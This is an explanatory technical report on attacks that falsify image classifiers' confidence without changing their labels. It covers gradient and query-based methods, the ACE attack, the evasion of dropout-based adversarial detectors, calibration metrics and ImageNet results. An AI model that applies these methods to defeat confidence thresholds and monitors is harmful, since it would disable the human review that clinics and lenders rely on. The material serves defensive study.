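# Adversarial attacks that corrupt a classifier's confidence while leaving its predictions unchanged

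## How confidence can be falsified while the answer stays the same

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as skin photographs into harmless and dangerous. Many classifiers are neural networks that output both a category, called the label, and a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence, which estimates how probable that label is. People and other programs use the confidence to decide which answers to act on, which to check by hand and which to ignore. An attacker can raise or lower the confidence without changing the label by making small, deliberate changes to the input. Researchers have studied these label-preserving attacks since about 2020, mostly on image classifiers.

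*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a company that lends money on a classifier's advice. The company approves only applicants whom the classifier labels as good borrowers with high confidence, and it sets the cutoff by how much risk it can bear. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company alters the inputs so that future defaulters get high confidence and good borrowers get low confidence, without changing any labels. The company monitors its model's accuracy and pays for a service that screens inputs for tampering. The accuracy monitor doesn't detect the attack, because the classifier gets as many applicants right as before. The screening service has smaller alterations to detect than if the attacker were changing labels, because changing confidence requires less alteration.

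Some invented numbers make the damage visible. Suppose the classifier labels 100 applicants as likely to repay and is right about 90 of them. The company has money for 50 loans and gives them to the 50 applicants with the highest confidence, of whom 1 normally defaults. If the attacker lifts all 10 future defaulters to the top of the list, the company makes 10 bad loans instead of 1, and accuracy over the 100 applicants is still 90%. A company that tracked defaults among the loans it had granted would notice eventually, but only after the borrowers stopped paying. (The lender is a thought experiment. Galil and El-Yaniv ran their experiments on photographs, and a bank can verify an income figure in a way that nobody verifies a pixel.)

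Clinics face the same risk. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who checks a tumour outline more carefully when the software marks it as uncertain. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that in medicine, a model's confidence as well as its accuracy drives what happens to the patient next, and that a model can remain correct while its confidence becomes far too high or far too low.

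### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the confidence.

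Suppose a network sorts skin photographs into three classes and labels one photograph "mole". The example below uses invented figures to show the actual arithmetic.

| | Raw scores | Mole | Melanoma | Other | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.86, 0.41, 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Mole |
| After an attack that lowers confidence | 0.32, 0.07, 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | Mole |
| After an attack that raises confidence | 5.51, 0.41, 0 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.004 | Mole |

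A classifier's label depends only on which class has the largest score, while its confidence depends on how far apart the scores are. An attacker can therefore change the confidence a great deal without changing the label. If a clinic sends every photograph with confidence below 0.90 to a doctor, an attack that lowers a photograph's confidence from 0.95 to below the cutoff creates a needless referral. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 changes nothing, because the photograph had already passed the cutoff. Raising confidence helps the attacker when a photograph starts below the cutoff, especially if its label is wrong.

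With $K$ classes, the predicted class must have at least $1/K$ of the probability, so an attack that leaves the prediction unchanged cannot lower confidence below one third here, or below one half with two classes. With a hundred classes, confidence can fall to almost 0.01.

### What people use the number for

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Fillioux and colleagues write this as $P(y = \hat{y}(x) \mid p_{\hat{y}(x)}(x) = t) = t$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1, where $y$ is the true label, $\hat{y}(x)$ the predicted one and $p_{\hat{y}(x)}(x)$ the confidence. One can check this only over many predictions. A single wrong answer at 0.95 does not show that a classifier is miscalibrated, since 1 in 20 such answers should be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification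 for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that such an error is still dangerous because the high confidence gives false assurance and people may not question the answer, whereas high uncertainty would have let a person step in.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Galil and El-Yaniv use the example of ResNet18, a small image network that classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes). When the network abstains on the 20% of photographs with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the remaining 80% rises to about 99.5%. An attacker who scrambles the confidence scores can remove this gain while leaving accuracy on the full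 set at about 95%.

Selective prediction and calibration can fail separately. Ranking cases requires only that their confidences be in the right order. If an attacker compressed every confidence into the range from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing their order, a lender that funds the top 50 applicants would still choose the same 50 people, but a lender with a fixed cutoff of 0.9 would fund nobody.

Confidence can be low for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. Even a perfect model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when it is given a picture of an object unlike anything in its training data. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues note in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) that softmax probabilities account only for aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic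 uncertainty, engineers train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree (a deep ensemble), or run one network many times with random units switched off and measure the spread of its outputs (Monte Carlo dropout). Gillis and Trappenberg warn against taking the division too literally, because it is a modelling convention and the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of model and input features. The distinction matters to an attacker mainly because it provides more than one number to falsify.

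### How an attacker moves the number

These attacks have a perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. For images, it often limits how much any single pixel's value can change. Ledda and colleagues used limits between 1/255 and 8/255, or one to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Galil and El-Yaniv give two reasons why label-preserving attacks can work with small budgets. First, they don't have to push the input across the boundary between two classes. Second, they can partly succeed. An attack that gives one wrong answer higher confidence than one right answer already does some harm, whereas an ordinary attack achieves nothing if the input doesn't cross the boundary.

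The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. Hiding the confidence scores from outsiders gives limited protection, because Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack computes the change on ten substitute networks and needs only labels from the target.

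Three techniques recur throughout the research.

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which some quantity rises fastest, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Usually the quantity is the network's loss (its error measure), which gives $x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. To attack confidence, the attacker puts the confidence itself in place of the loss, then adds the step to raise it or subtracts the step to lower it. If the label flips, they retry with a smaller step.
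- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the input back inside the budget. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes it as the standard first-order attack, meaning the standard attack among those that rely on gradients.
- Query-based random search needs no gradients. The attacker makes a random change, submits the result and reads the new confidence. They keep the change if the confidence has moved the right way and the label is the same, and discard it otherwise. A few hundred rounds of this can be enough.

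### Four goals, and which of them need the truth

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four types of attack. An underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the winning class and the runner-up, stopping just before the label flips. An overconfidence attack pushes the winning class's probability towards 1. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, so that high confidence indicates an error. A random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each input and moves the confidence towards it. The random attack does less damage in theory, but its confidence scores are less extreme and look more reasonable, even though they carry almost no information.

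| Goal | Confidence on correct predictions | Confidence on wrong predictions | Needs the true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Down | Down | No |
| Overconfidence | Up | Up | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | Down | Up | Yes |
| Random confidence | To a random value | To a random value | No |

Only maximum miscalibration requires the true label, because the attacker must know whether a prediction is right before choosing which way to move its confidence. The other three attacks require only the predicted label, which the attacker can get from the model. Galil and El-Yaniv, whose attack is of the maximum miscalibration type, concede that needing the true label is a weakness for large-scale use. They suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or ignore the true labels and raise confidence whenever the lender's model approves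 an application and lower it whenever the model refuses one. The problem hardly arises in some settings, such as when a borrower who plans to default knows the correct label for their own application.

### Integrity and availability

Ledda and colleagues write both basic directions as one problem: find the change $\delta$, within the budget, that minimises $\gamma \cdot U(x + \delta)$, where $U$ is the uncertainty estimate. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the overconfidence attack and $\gamma = -1$ the underconfidence attack. The formula does not require the label to stay the same, but Obadinma and colleagues add that as an explicit condition. Ledda and colleagues also assign each direction to a traditional computer security category.

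They class overconfidence as a threat to integrity. The system keeps running and people keep using it, but it now assigns high confidence to answers it should have flagged, in particular wrong predictions and predictions on kinds of input absent from the training data. Their example is a crowd-counting tool that police use to watch for dangerous crowding. The tool undercounts in bad light, but officers normally see a wide error margin and know to disregard the figure. If an attacker shrinks the margin, officers trust the undercount, and people may die.

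They class underconfidence as a threat to availability. If every prediction comes out as unreliable, operators and downstream programs stop using the predictions, so the system is effectively unavailable even though each answer is still correct. In the clinic, the doctor ends up rechecking scans unnecessarily. This fits NIST's definition of an availability breakdown, which is interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a service. Overconfidence attacks fit NIST's integrity definition less closely. They force a system to misperform against its objectives, which the definition covers, but it also mentions producing predictions that suit the attacker, and these attacks leave the model's predictions unchanged.

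The classification is sensible, but it describes only the usual effect of an attack. For example, a bank might block a payment only when its classifier labels the payment "fraud" with confidence above 0.9. A thief who lowers the confidence on their own payment to 0.6 has carried out an underconfidence attack, and the result is a theft, while the service keeps running for everyone else.

### The difference from a confident mistake

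Most research on adversarial examples concerns inputs that an attacker has altered to make the network give a wrong label. The network can also be highly confident in that label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used an attack with a setting that controls how strongly the network favours the wrong class. The result is easy to confuse with that of an overconfidence attack, because the final output can be identical.

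Suppose that, after an attack, a network labels two photographs of melanomas "mole" with a confidence of 0.97. Before the attack, it had correctly labelled the first one "melanoma", so the attack caused a confident misclassification and lowered accuracy. It had already labelled the second one "mole", but with a confidence of 0.55, which under the clinic's rule would have sent the photograph to a doctor. Attacking the second photograph left accuracy unchanged but removed the low confidence that would have triggered the doctor's review.

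This limits an overconfidence attack to the mistakes the classifier already makes, so a model that is right 95% of the time leaves the attacker 5% of cases to exploit. However, the attack gets past two safeguards. Monitoring accuracy does not reveal it, because accuracy stays the same. A confidence threshold does not stop it either, because the attack falsifies the confidence that the threshold checks. Such a threshold can catch ordinary adversarial inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv observe that an input that has only just crossed a class boundary may have a very high uncertainty estimate because it is still close to the boundary.

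### Where the idea came from

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, based a defence on the assumption that adversarial inputs lie away from the region that real data occupy, so a network should be unsure about them. They ran each input through a network 50 times with random units switched off and used the variance of the outputs as a warning sign. Combined with a measure of how far the input lay from the training data, this variance separated adversarial handwritten digits from normal and noisy ones with a score of 92.6% (guessing gives 50%). *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reports the same kind of separation but cautions that adversarial inputs needed much more research. This work rested on the assumption about where adversarial inputs lie, which *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial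 Example Detection* (2018) explicitly treats as a hypothesis.

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout detector against an attacker who knew about it. When the attacker did not know, the detector caught 75% of adversarial digits and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs. To evade it, they took several copies of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and searched for an input that every copy would put in the same wrong class. The variance across the copies was then close to zero, so the detector did not flag the input. This worked 98% of the time, but it required larger changes to the images, which were nearly visible on the digits. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they examined that was not completely broken. They also remarked in passing that an adversary can easily control a network's reported confidence, but their attack still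 aimed to produce a wrong label and reduced uncertainty only to avoid detection.

In 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues introduced uncertainty attacks, which target a model's uncertainty estimates by making familiar inputs look unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones look familiar. They tested the attacks on Dirichlet-based models, which estimate both types of uncertainty in one pass. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) notes that such attacks were limited to one type of model and often changed the predictions too. In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv introduced a method without either limit. It left every predicted label unchanged and worked on plain softmax confidence, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

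The idea spread slowly. Ledda and colleagues overlooked both papers when they wrote in 2023 that earlier research had treated uncertainty only as a tool for detecting attacks. Obadinma and colleagues, who extended the problem to all four goals in 2024 under the name "calibration attacks", credit Galil and El-Yaniv with first identifying it.

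## Mathematical limits and what the metrics register

Galil and El-Yaniv judged their attack mainly by how badly it disrupted the ranking of a classifier's predictions by confidence. Obadinma and colleagues judged theirs by how far confidence drifted from accuracy. An attack can do the worst possible damage of one kind while a metric for the other kind improves, so readers can learn little from an experimental result without knowing which metric the researchers used and the worst value it could have reached with every predicted label unchanged.

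### Six metrics

Suppose a classifier makes $N$ predictions. Let $p_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy $q$ is the average of the $c_i$.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions of similar confidence into bins. In each bin $B_m$, which holds $n_m$ predictions, one takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

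$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Obadinma and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. They also reported the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error (KS error), which needs no bins. It is the largest absolute value that the running total of $c_i - p_i$, divided by $N$, reaches when the predictions are added in order of confidence.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposed a signed ECE, which is ECE without the absolute value. It is positive when the classifier is mostly underconfident and negative when it is mostly overconfident. Without the absolute value, the binning doesn't affect the sum, so the signed ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence (own derivation). The running total in the KS error ends at this value, so the KS error is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed ECE.

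The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) use the probabilities of all classes. For each prediction, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_{ij} - o_{ij})^2$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ for input $i$, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $j is the true class and 0 otherwise. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2. NLL is the average of $-\ln p_{iy}$, where $p_{iy}$ is the probability given to the true class, and it has no upper limit. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes ECE and the Brier score as the usual measures of how reliable confidence scores are. The Brier score and NLL normally reflect both accuracy and the quality of the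 probabilities. A label-preserving attack leaves accuracy unchanged, so any change in either score comes from the probabilities alone.

The last metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), measures ranking. One sorts the predictions from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on down to all $N$. AURC is the average of these error rates:

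$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

Lower values are better. Only the order of the scores matters, and Galil and El-Yaniv point out that the scores need not be probabilities.

### How far an attack can push calibration error

With the label fixed, every confidence lies between $1/K$ and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes. At exactly $1/K$ all classes tie and the label depends on how the software breaks ties, so an attacker would stop slightly above it. The limits below assume an attacker who can reach either end of this range on every input, which a real attacker with a small budget usually cannot do.

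If the attacker lowers every confidence to $1/K$, all predictions fall in one bin with accuracy $q$ and average confidence $1/K$, so ECE is $q - 1/K$. Raising every confidence to 1 also puts all predictions in one bin, and ECE is then $1 - q$.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a real case of the lower extreme, though no attacker caused it. A two-class model had an average confidence of 50.00007%, and its calibration error was 38.96%, which is its accuracy minus 50%. Off-the-shelf code for calibration error failed on scores so close together, so the researchers had to compute the value by hand.

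For maximum miscalibration, Proposition 3.1 of Obadinma and colleagues gives an upper bound of $1 - q/K$. Their proof looks at the two bins that the attack leaves occupied and assumes bins one percentage point wide. One can also prove the bound from single predictions, for any choice of bins (own derivation). Multiplying each bin's gap by its size gives

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \Big|\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - p_i)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|c_i - p_i|$$

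The inequality holds because gaps of opposite sign can cancel inside a bin, but they can never add up to more than their total size. A correct prediction has a gap of $1 - p_i$, which is at most $1 - 1/K$. A wrong one has a gap of $p_i$, which is at most 1. A share $q$ of the predictions is correct and a share $1 - q$ is wrong, so

$$\text{ECE} \le q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

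The attack reaches the bound whenever $1/K$ and 1 fall into different bins, because then nothing cancels.

The random confidence attack has no extreme to reach, but one can compute what it does on average. With narrow bins, ECE is the average distance between $q$ and a random point between $1/K$ and 1. The table gives all four values for a classifier with 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, the accuracy of one of the networks that Obadinma and colleagues attacked. (The KS, signed and random figures are own derivations.)

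| Ideal attack | ECE | ECE for $q = 0.881$, $K = 100$ | KS error | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | $q - 1/K$ | 0.871 | 0.871 | +0.871 |
| Overconfidence | $1 - q$ | 0.119 | 0.119 | −0.119 |
| Maximum miscalibration | $1 - q/K$ | 0.991 | 0.872 | +0.753 |
| Random confidence | $\dfrac{(q - 1/K)^2 + (1-q)^2}{2(1 - 1/K)}$ | 0.390 | 0.383 | +0.376 |

Higher accuracy raises the maximum ECE that an underconfidence attack can cause and lowers the maximum that an overconfidence attack can cause. If a classifier is right 99% of the time and every confidence is 1, its ECE is only 0.01, even though it makes every mistake with full confidence. The ECE is small because mistakes are rare, and it doesn't measure how much harm each one causes.

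*The Confidence Trap* derives the same $q - 1/K$ for underconfidence but a different formula for overconfidence, $[(K-2)q + 1]/K$. This formula can't be right, because it gives an error of $(K-1)/K$ for a classifier that is always correct and fully confident, where the true value is 0. The paper uses a version of ECE that checks the probability of each class separately, and its proof counts correct predictions of other classes as if they belonged to the class being checked. The proof's starting definition gives $2(1-q)/K$ instead (own derivation).

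### How bad a ranking can get

AURC also has a ceiling when the labels are fixed. Let $e = 1 - q$ be the error rate. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong prediction ahead of every right one. While coverage $t$ is below $e$, the system answers only with errors and the selective risk is 1. Beyond that point all the errors are already in, so the risk is $e/t$ and falls as correct answers join. For a large test set the average over all coverages is (own derivation)

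$$\text{AURC}_{\text{worst}} = e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{t}\,dt = e(1 - \ln e)$$

For a classifier with error rate $e$, the best ranking puts every error last and gives an AURC of $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$. A random order gives $e$ on average, because any randomly chosen group of predictions has an expected error rate of $e$. An AURC above $e$ therefore means that the confidence scores rank predictions worse than a random order would.

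A classifier that gets two of ten predictions wrong has 80% accuracy regardless of how its confidence ranks them, but its AURC depends on the ranking. If the errors rank last, the error rate is 0 for the top one through the top eight predictions, then 1/9 for the top nine and 2/10 for all ten. These rates add up to 0.311, so their average, the AURC, is about 0.031. If the errors rank first, the error rates are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which add up to 4.858, for an AURC of about 0.486. The formula gives 0.522 for $e = 0.2$, which is too high for such a short list because the formula treats coverage as continuous.

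Galil and El-Yaniv drew the worst curve for EfficientNetB0, a compact image network that misclassifies 22.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. In that worst case, the network's most confident 22% of answers would all be wrong. The worst AURC under the formula is 0.558, compared with 0.069 before any attack. Their strongest attack with full access to the network came within 0.005 of that maximum.

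### Attacks that a metric misses or rewards

The next table shows the effects of different attacks on ten predictions, eight correct and two wrong, by a classifier with 100 classes. To keep the arithmetic simple, all correct predictions share one confidence and both wrong ones share another. The figures are this report's own calculations, using 15 bins.

| | Confidence of the 8 correct | Confidence of the 2 wrong | ECE | KS error | Signed ECE | AURC |
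|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.110 | −0.070 | 0.031 |
| All lowered, order kept | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.270 | +0.270 | 0.031 |
| All raised, order kept | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.188 | 0.196 | −0.188 | 0.031 |
| Errors lifted just above the rest | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.014 | 0.152 | −0.014 | 0.486 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.992 | 0.792 | +0.592 | 0.486 |

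Lowering every confidence score while keeping the scores distinct and in the same order triples ECE but does not change AURC. If every score falls to exactly the same value, the ranking is lost too.

An attack that raises every confidence while keeping the order is more worrying, because ECE rises only from 0.150 to 0.188 and AURC does not change. A clinic that sends every case below 0.90 to a doctor would have caught both errors before the attack but catches neither afterward. Detecting this damage requires measuring selective risk at the clinic's cutoff, where it rises from 0 to 20%.

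When the attacker raises the confidence of the wrong predictions just above that of the correct ones, ECE falls by a factor of ten, but the confidence ranking becomes the worst possible. An engineer who monitored only accuracy and ECE would conclude that the classifier had improved.

Overconfidence attacks have also lowered ECE in experiments. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer (a type of image network) that classified 93.5% of its test photographs correctly. Its average confidence had been 0.882, about five points too low. The attack raised it to 0.974, about four points too high, and ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043. The researchers note that overconfidence attacks harm calibration more in less accurate models.

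The Brier score and NLL can also move in opposite directions under an overconfidence attack. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 96% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.90, and an attacker raises every confidence to 0.999 (own calculation). ECE improves from 0.060 to 0.039 and the Brier score from 0.084 to 0.080, while NLL worsens from 0.193 to 0.277. On a wrong answer, the probability of the true class drops from 0.1 to 0.001, which adds 4.6 to that prediction's NLL. On a correct answer, NLL falls by about 0.10, so it takes 44 correct answers to offset one error, compared with 19 for the Brier score. NLL is therefore better for detecting confident mistakes, though a single wrong prediction with near-zero probability on the true class can dominate the average.

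Whether an engineer can undo the damage also depends on the kind of damage. Suppose the engineer recalibrates by applying a strictly increasing function to every confidence score. If the attacker lowered all the scores but kept their order, a suitable function can restore ECE. If the attacker gave the errors the highest scores, no such function can improve AURC, because the order stays the same and each coverage level therefore includes the same predictions. A decreasing function would repair the ranking after a perfect maximum miscalibration attack, but it would ruin the ranking of the inputs the attacker had left alone.

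Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, is a slight exception. It divides all raw scores by one constant before the softmax. With two classes this preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence, but with more it can change the ranking slightly, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. For example, raw scores of (1, 0, −20) give a confidence of 0.731 and scores of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.752. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the confidences to 0.622 and 0.552, which reverses their order (own calculation). This offers no real hope of repair, because the reversal depends on how the raw scores are distributed and is unrelated to which prediction is right.

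### What bins and signs hide

ECE did not reflect the scrambled ranking in the table because confidences of 0.81 and 0.83 fall into the same bin. Inside that bin, the correct predictions were underconfident by 0.19 and the wrong ones overconfident by 0.83, but these gaps almost cancelled when weighted by the number of predictions in each group. Bins narrow enough to separate the two groups would have given an ECE of 0.318. Obadinma and colleagues warn that ECE can understate miscalibration because of such cancellation, and also because it is sensitive to the number of bins.

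Narrower bins do not always help, because each bin then holds fewer predictions and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. In the extreme case of one prediction per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence is always 0.8 would get an ECE of 0.32 (own calculation). The KS error does not use bins, and in the table it did reflect the scrambled ranking, with a value of 0.152. However, it records only the largest value of a running total. Under ideal maximum miscalibration, this total rises to 0.872 over the correct predictions and then falls over the wrong ones, so the attack looks barely worse than plain underconfidence, which scores 0.871.

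Neither metric shows whether confidence is too high or too low. Seligmann and colleagues introduced signed ECE because previously only a chart of accuracy against confidence showed the direction, and because they considered overconfidence worse in practice for anyone deciding whether to trust a prediction. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues proposed the same idea for research on attacks in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), since an attacker may push confidence either way. In one classifier they tested, an overconfidence attack moved the signed error from 0.11 to −0.01. Plain ECE might show this as better calibration, but the change of sign shows that the attack raised confidence from below the accuracy to above it.

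Their version differs in two ways that affect comparisons between results. It uses the midpoint of each bin instead of the average confidence, which can shift the result by up to half a bin's width. The printed formula also subtracts accuracy from confidence, which would make underconfidence negative, but underconfidence is positive in the paper's text and tables, as it is in Seligmann and colleagues' version.

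Signed ECE can be zero for a classifier that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, as Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge. They found that this rarely matters because most models err in one direction on nearly all predictions, and they also report unsigned ECE. An attacker, however, need not keep the errors in one direction. With 100 classes and an accuracy of 50.25%, an ideal maximum miscalibration attack gives a signed ECE of zero and an unsigned ECE of 0.995 (own calculation).

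*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation for two-class models by splitting calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are never negative and add up to the total. The same split applied to the 100-class classifier in the earlier table would give 0.872 of underconfidence and 0.119 of overconfidence under maximum miscalibration, which describes the attack much better than a signed ECE of 0.753.

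### How far the attacker has to move the input

Attacks on confidence can use small perturbations because they don't have to move an image across the boundary between two classes. Galil and El-Yaniv picture a classifier of cats and dogs as a plane, where an image's distance from the boundary represents the classifier's confidence. Their attack pushes correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified ones away from it.

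One can put rough numbers on this picture (own derivation). With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$, the winner's raw score minus the loser's:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The decision boundary is where the margin $m$ equals 0. For small changes to the input, a network is roughly linear, so the margin changes in proportion to the perturbation. Changing the margin from $m$ to $m'$ then takes a fraction $|m - m'|/m$ of the perturbation that would flip the label.

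| Change in confidence | Change in margin | Perturbation, compared with flipping the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 2.94 to 2.20 | 25% |
| 0.95 to 0.60 | 2.94 to 0.41 | 86% |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 2.20 | About 10 times as much |

An attacker pushing a confident prediction below a clinic's cutoff of 0.90 needs a quarter of the perturbation required to flip its label. Changing how predictions rank by confidence can take even less. If a correct prediction has confidence 0.80 and a wrong one has 0.78, moving each by about 5% of its distance to the decision boundary is enough to swap their order.

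The argument does not hold for attacks that raise confidence. Lowering confidence always takes a smaller perturbation than flipping the label, because the attack has to stop before the decision boundary. Raising confidence moves the input away from the boundary, so the perturbation it needs has no such limit. For example, if a network labels a melanoma "mole" with a confidence of 0.55, raising that confidence above the cutoff takes about ten times the perturbation that would flip the label. This figure is only indicative, because the linear approximation is crude over that distance. Flipping the label would not help the attacker, because it would correct the mistake.

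The softmax also flattens near 1, so each further gain in confidence is harder. Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 takes about three times the change in margin of lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80. Obadinma and colleagues likewise found that their attack needed more queries to raise confidence than to lower it.

### Why a tie between two classes is not the minimum

With two classes, the decision boundary is also the point of greatest uncertainty, where both probabilities are 1/2, or $1/K$. With more classes, a prediction can be on a boundary and still have confidence far above the $1/K$ minimum. The boundary between "mole" and "melanoma", for example, contains every output in which those two classes tie for first place. Confidence there is 1/2 if the two share all the probability, and $1/K$ if all $K$ classes tie. To lower it from 1/2 to $1/K$, the attacker has to make all the remaining classes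 tie with the predicted class at once, without letting any overtake it.

The underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues minimises the gap between the top two classes. This gap is zero whether two classes tie for first or 100 do, so the objective cannot fall further once the top two are level. *The Confidence Trap* criticises the objective for this reason and replaces it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform output, $\sum_k p_k \ln(K p_k)$. For 100 classes, this divergence is 3.91 at a two-way tie and reaches zero only when all classes are equally likely (own calculation). Ledda and colleagues also used a uniform output as the target in their 2024 experiments.

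The choice of objective affects uncertainty estimates as well as confidence. Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which has a maximum of 4.61 for 100 classes. A two-way tie has an entropy of 0.69. An output that gives 0.5 to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 has the same confidence but an entropy of 2.99 (own calculation). A system that refers cases to a person when entropy is high might therefore fail to refer the two-way tie.

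Stopping at a two-way tie also lowers the maximum ECE an attack can reach. For the classifier with 88.1% accuracy and 100 classes, lowering every confidence to 1/2 gives an ECE of 0.381, compared with 0.871 if every confidence fell to the theoretical minimum of 0.01. A maximum miscalibration attack can reach 0.560 instead of 0.991 (own calculation). Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack on such a classifier left its average confidence at 0.465, close to a two-way tie and far above the minimum.

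## Test-time experiments on single image classifiers

In experiments on single image networks, attacks with small perturbation budgets came within a few percent of the worst possible ranking of predictions. The calibration errors these attacks caused were large but further from the theoretical maximum.

### How ACE works

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). It applies the fast gradient sign method to the confidence of one image at a time:

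1. Get the target network's label for the image and compare it with the true label.
2. Compute $\eta$, the sign of the gradient of the confidence in the network's label at every pixel.
3. If the label is correct, step down: $\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\eta$. If it is wrong, step up: $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\eta$.
4. Check the label of the new image. If it is the same as before, stop. If it has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and repeat step 3 from the original image.
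5. After 15 failed attempts, leave the image as it was.

The attacker computes the gradient only once per image, using the target network in the white-box version and the ten substitute networks in the black-box version.

Halving the step weakens the attack only a little. Suppose a step of size $d$ is just enough to flip the label. The first halved step that keeps the label is then between $d/2$ and $d$, so the image ends up at least halfway to the decision boundary (own derivation).

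### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five pretrained networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. White-box ACE with a budget of 0.005 raised the AURC of EfficientNetB0 from 69.1 to 553.3, near the theoretical worst of about 558 (AURC values in this section are multiplied by 1,000). Almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence were then wrong, even though the network still classified 77.67% of all images correctly. In one example, EfficientNetB0 had labelled a tank "tank" with high confidence and a pair of binoculars "tank" with low confidence. After the attack, the label on the binoculars had the higher confidence.

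| Network | Accuracy | AURC before | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 | Random order | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 300.9 | 223 | 558 |
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 456.6 | 240 | 582 |
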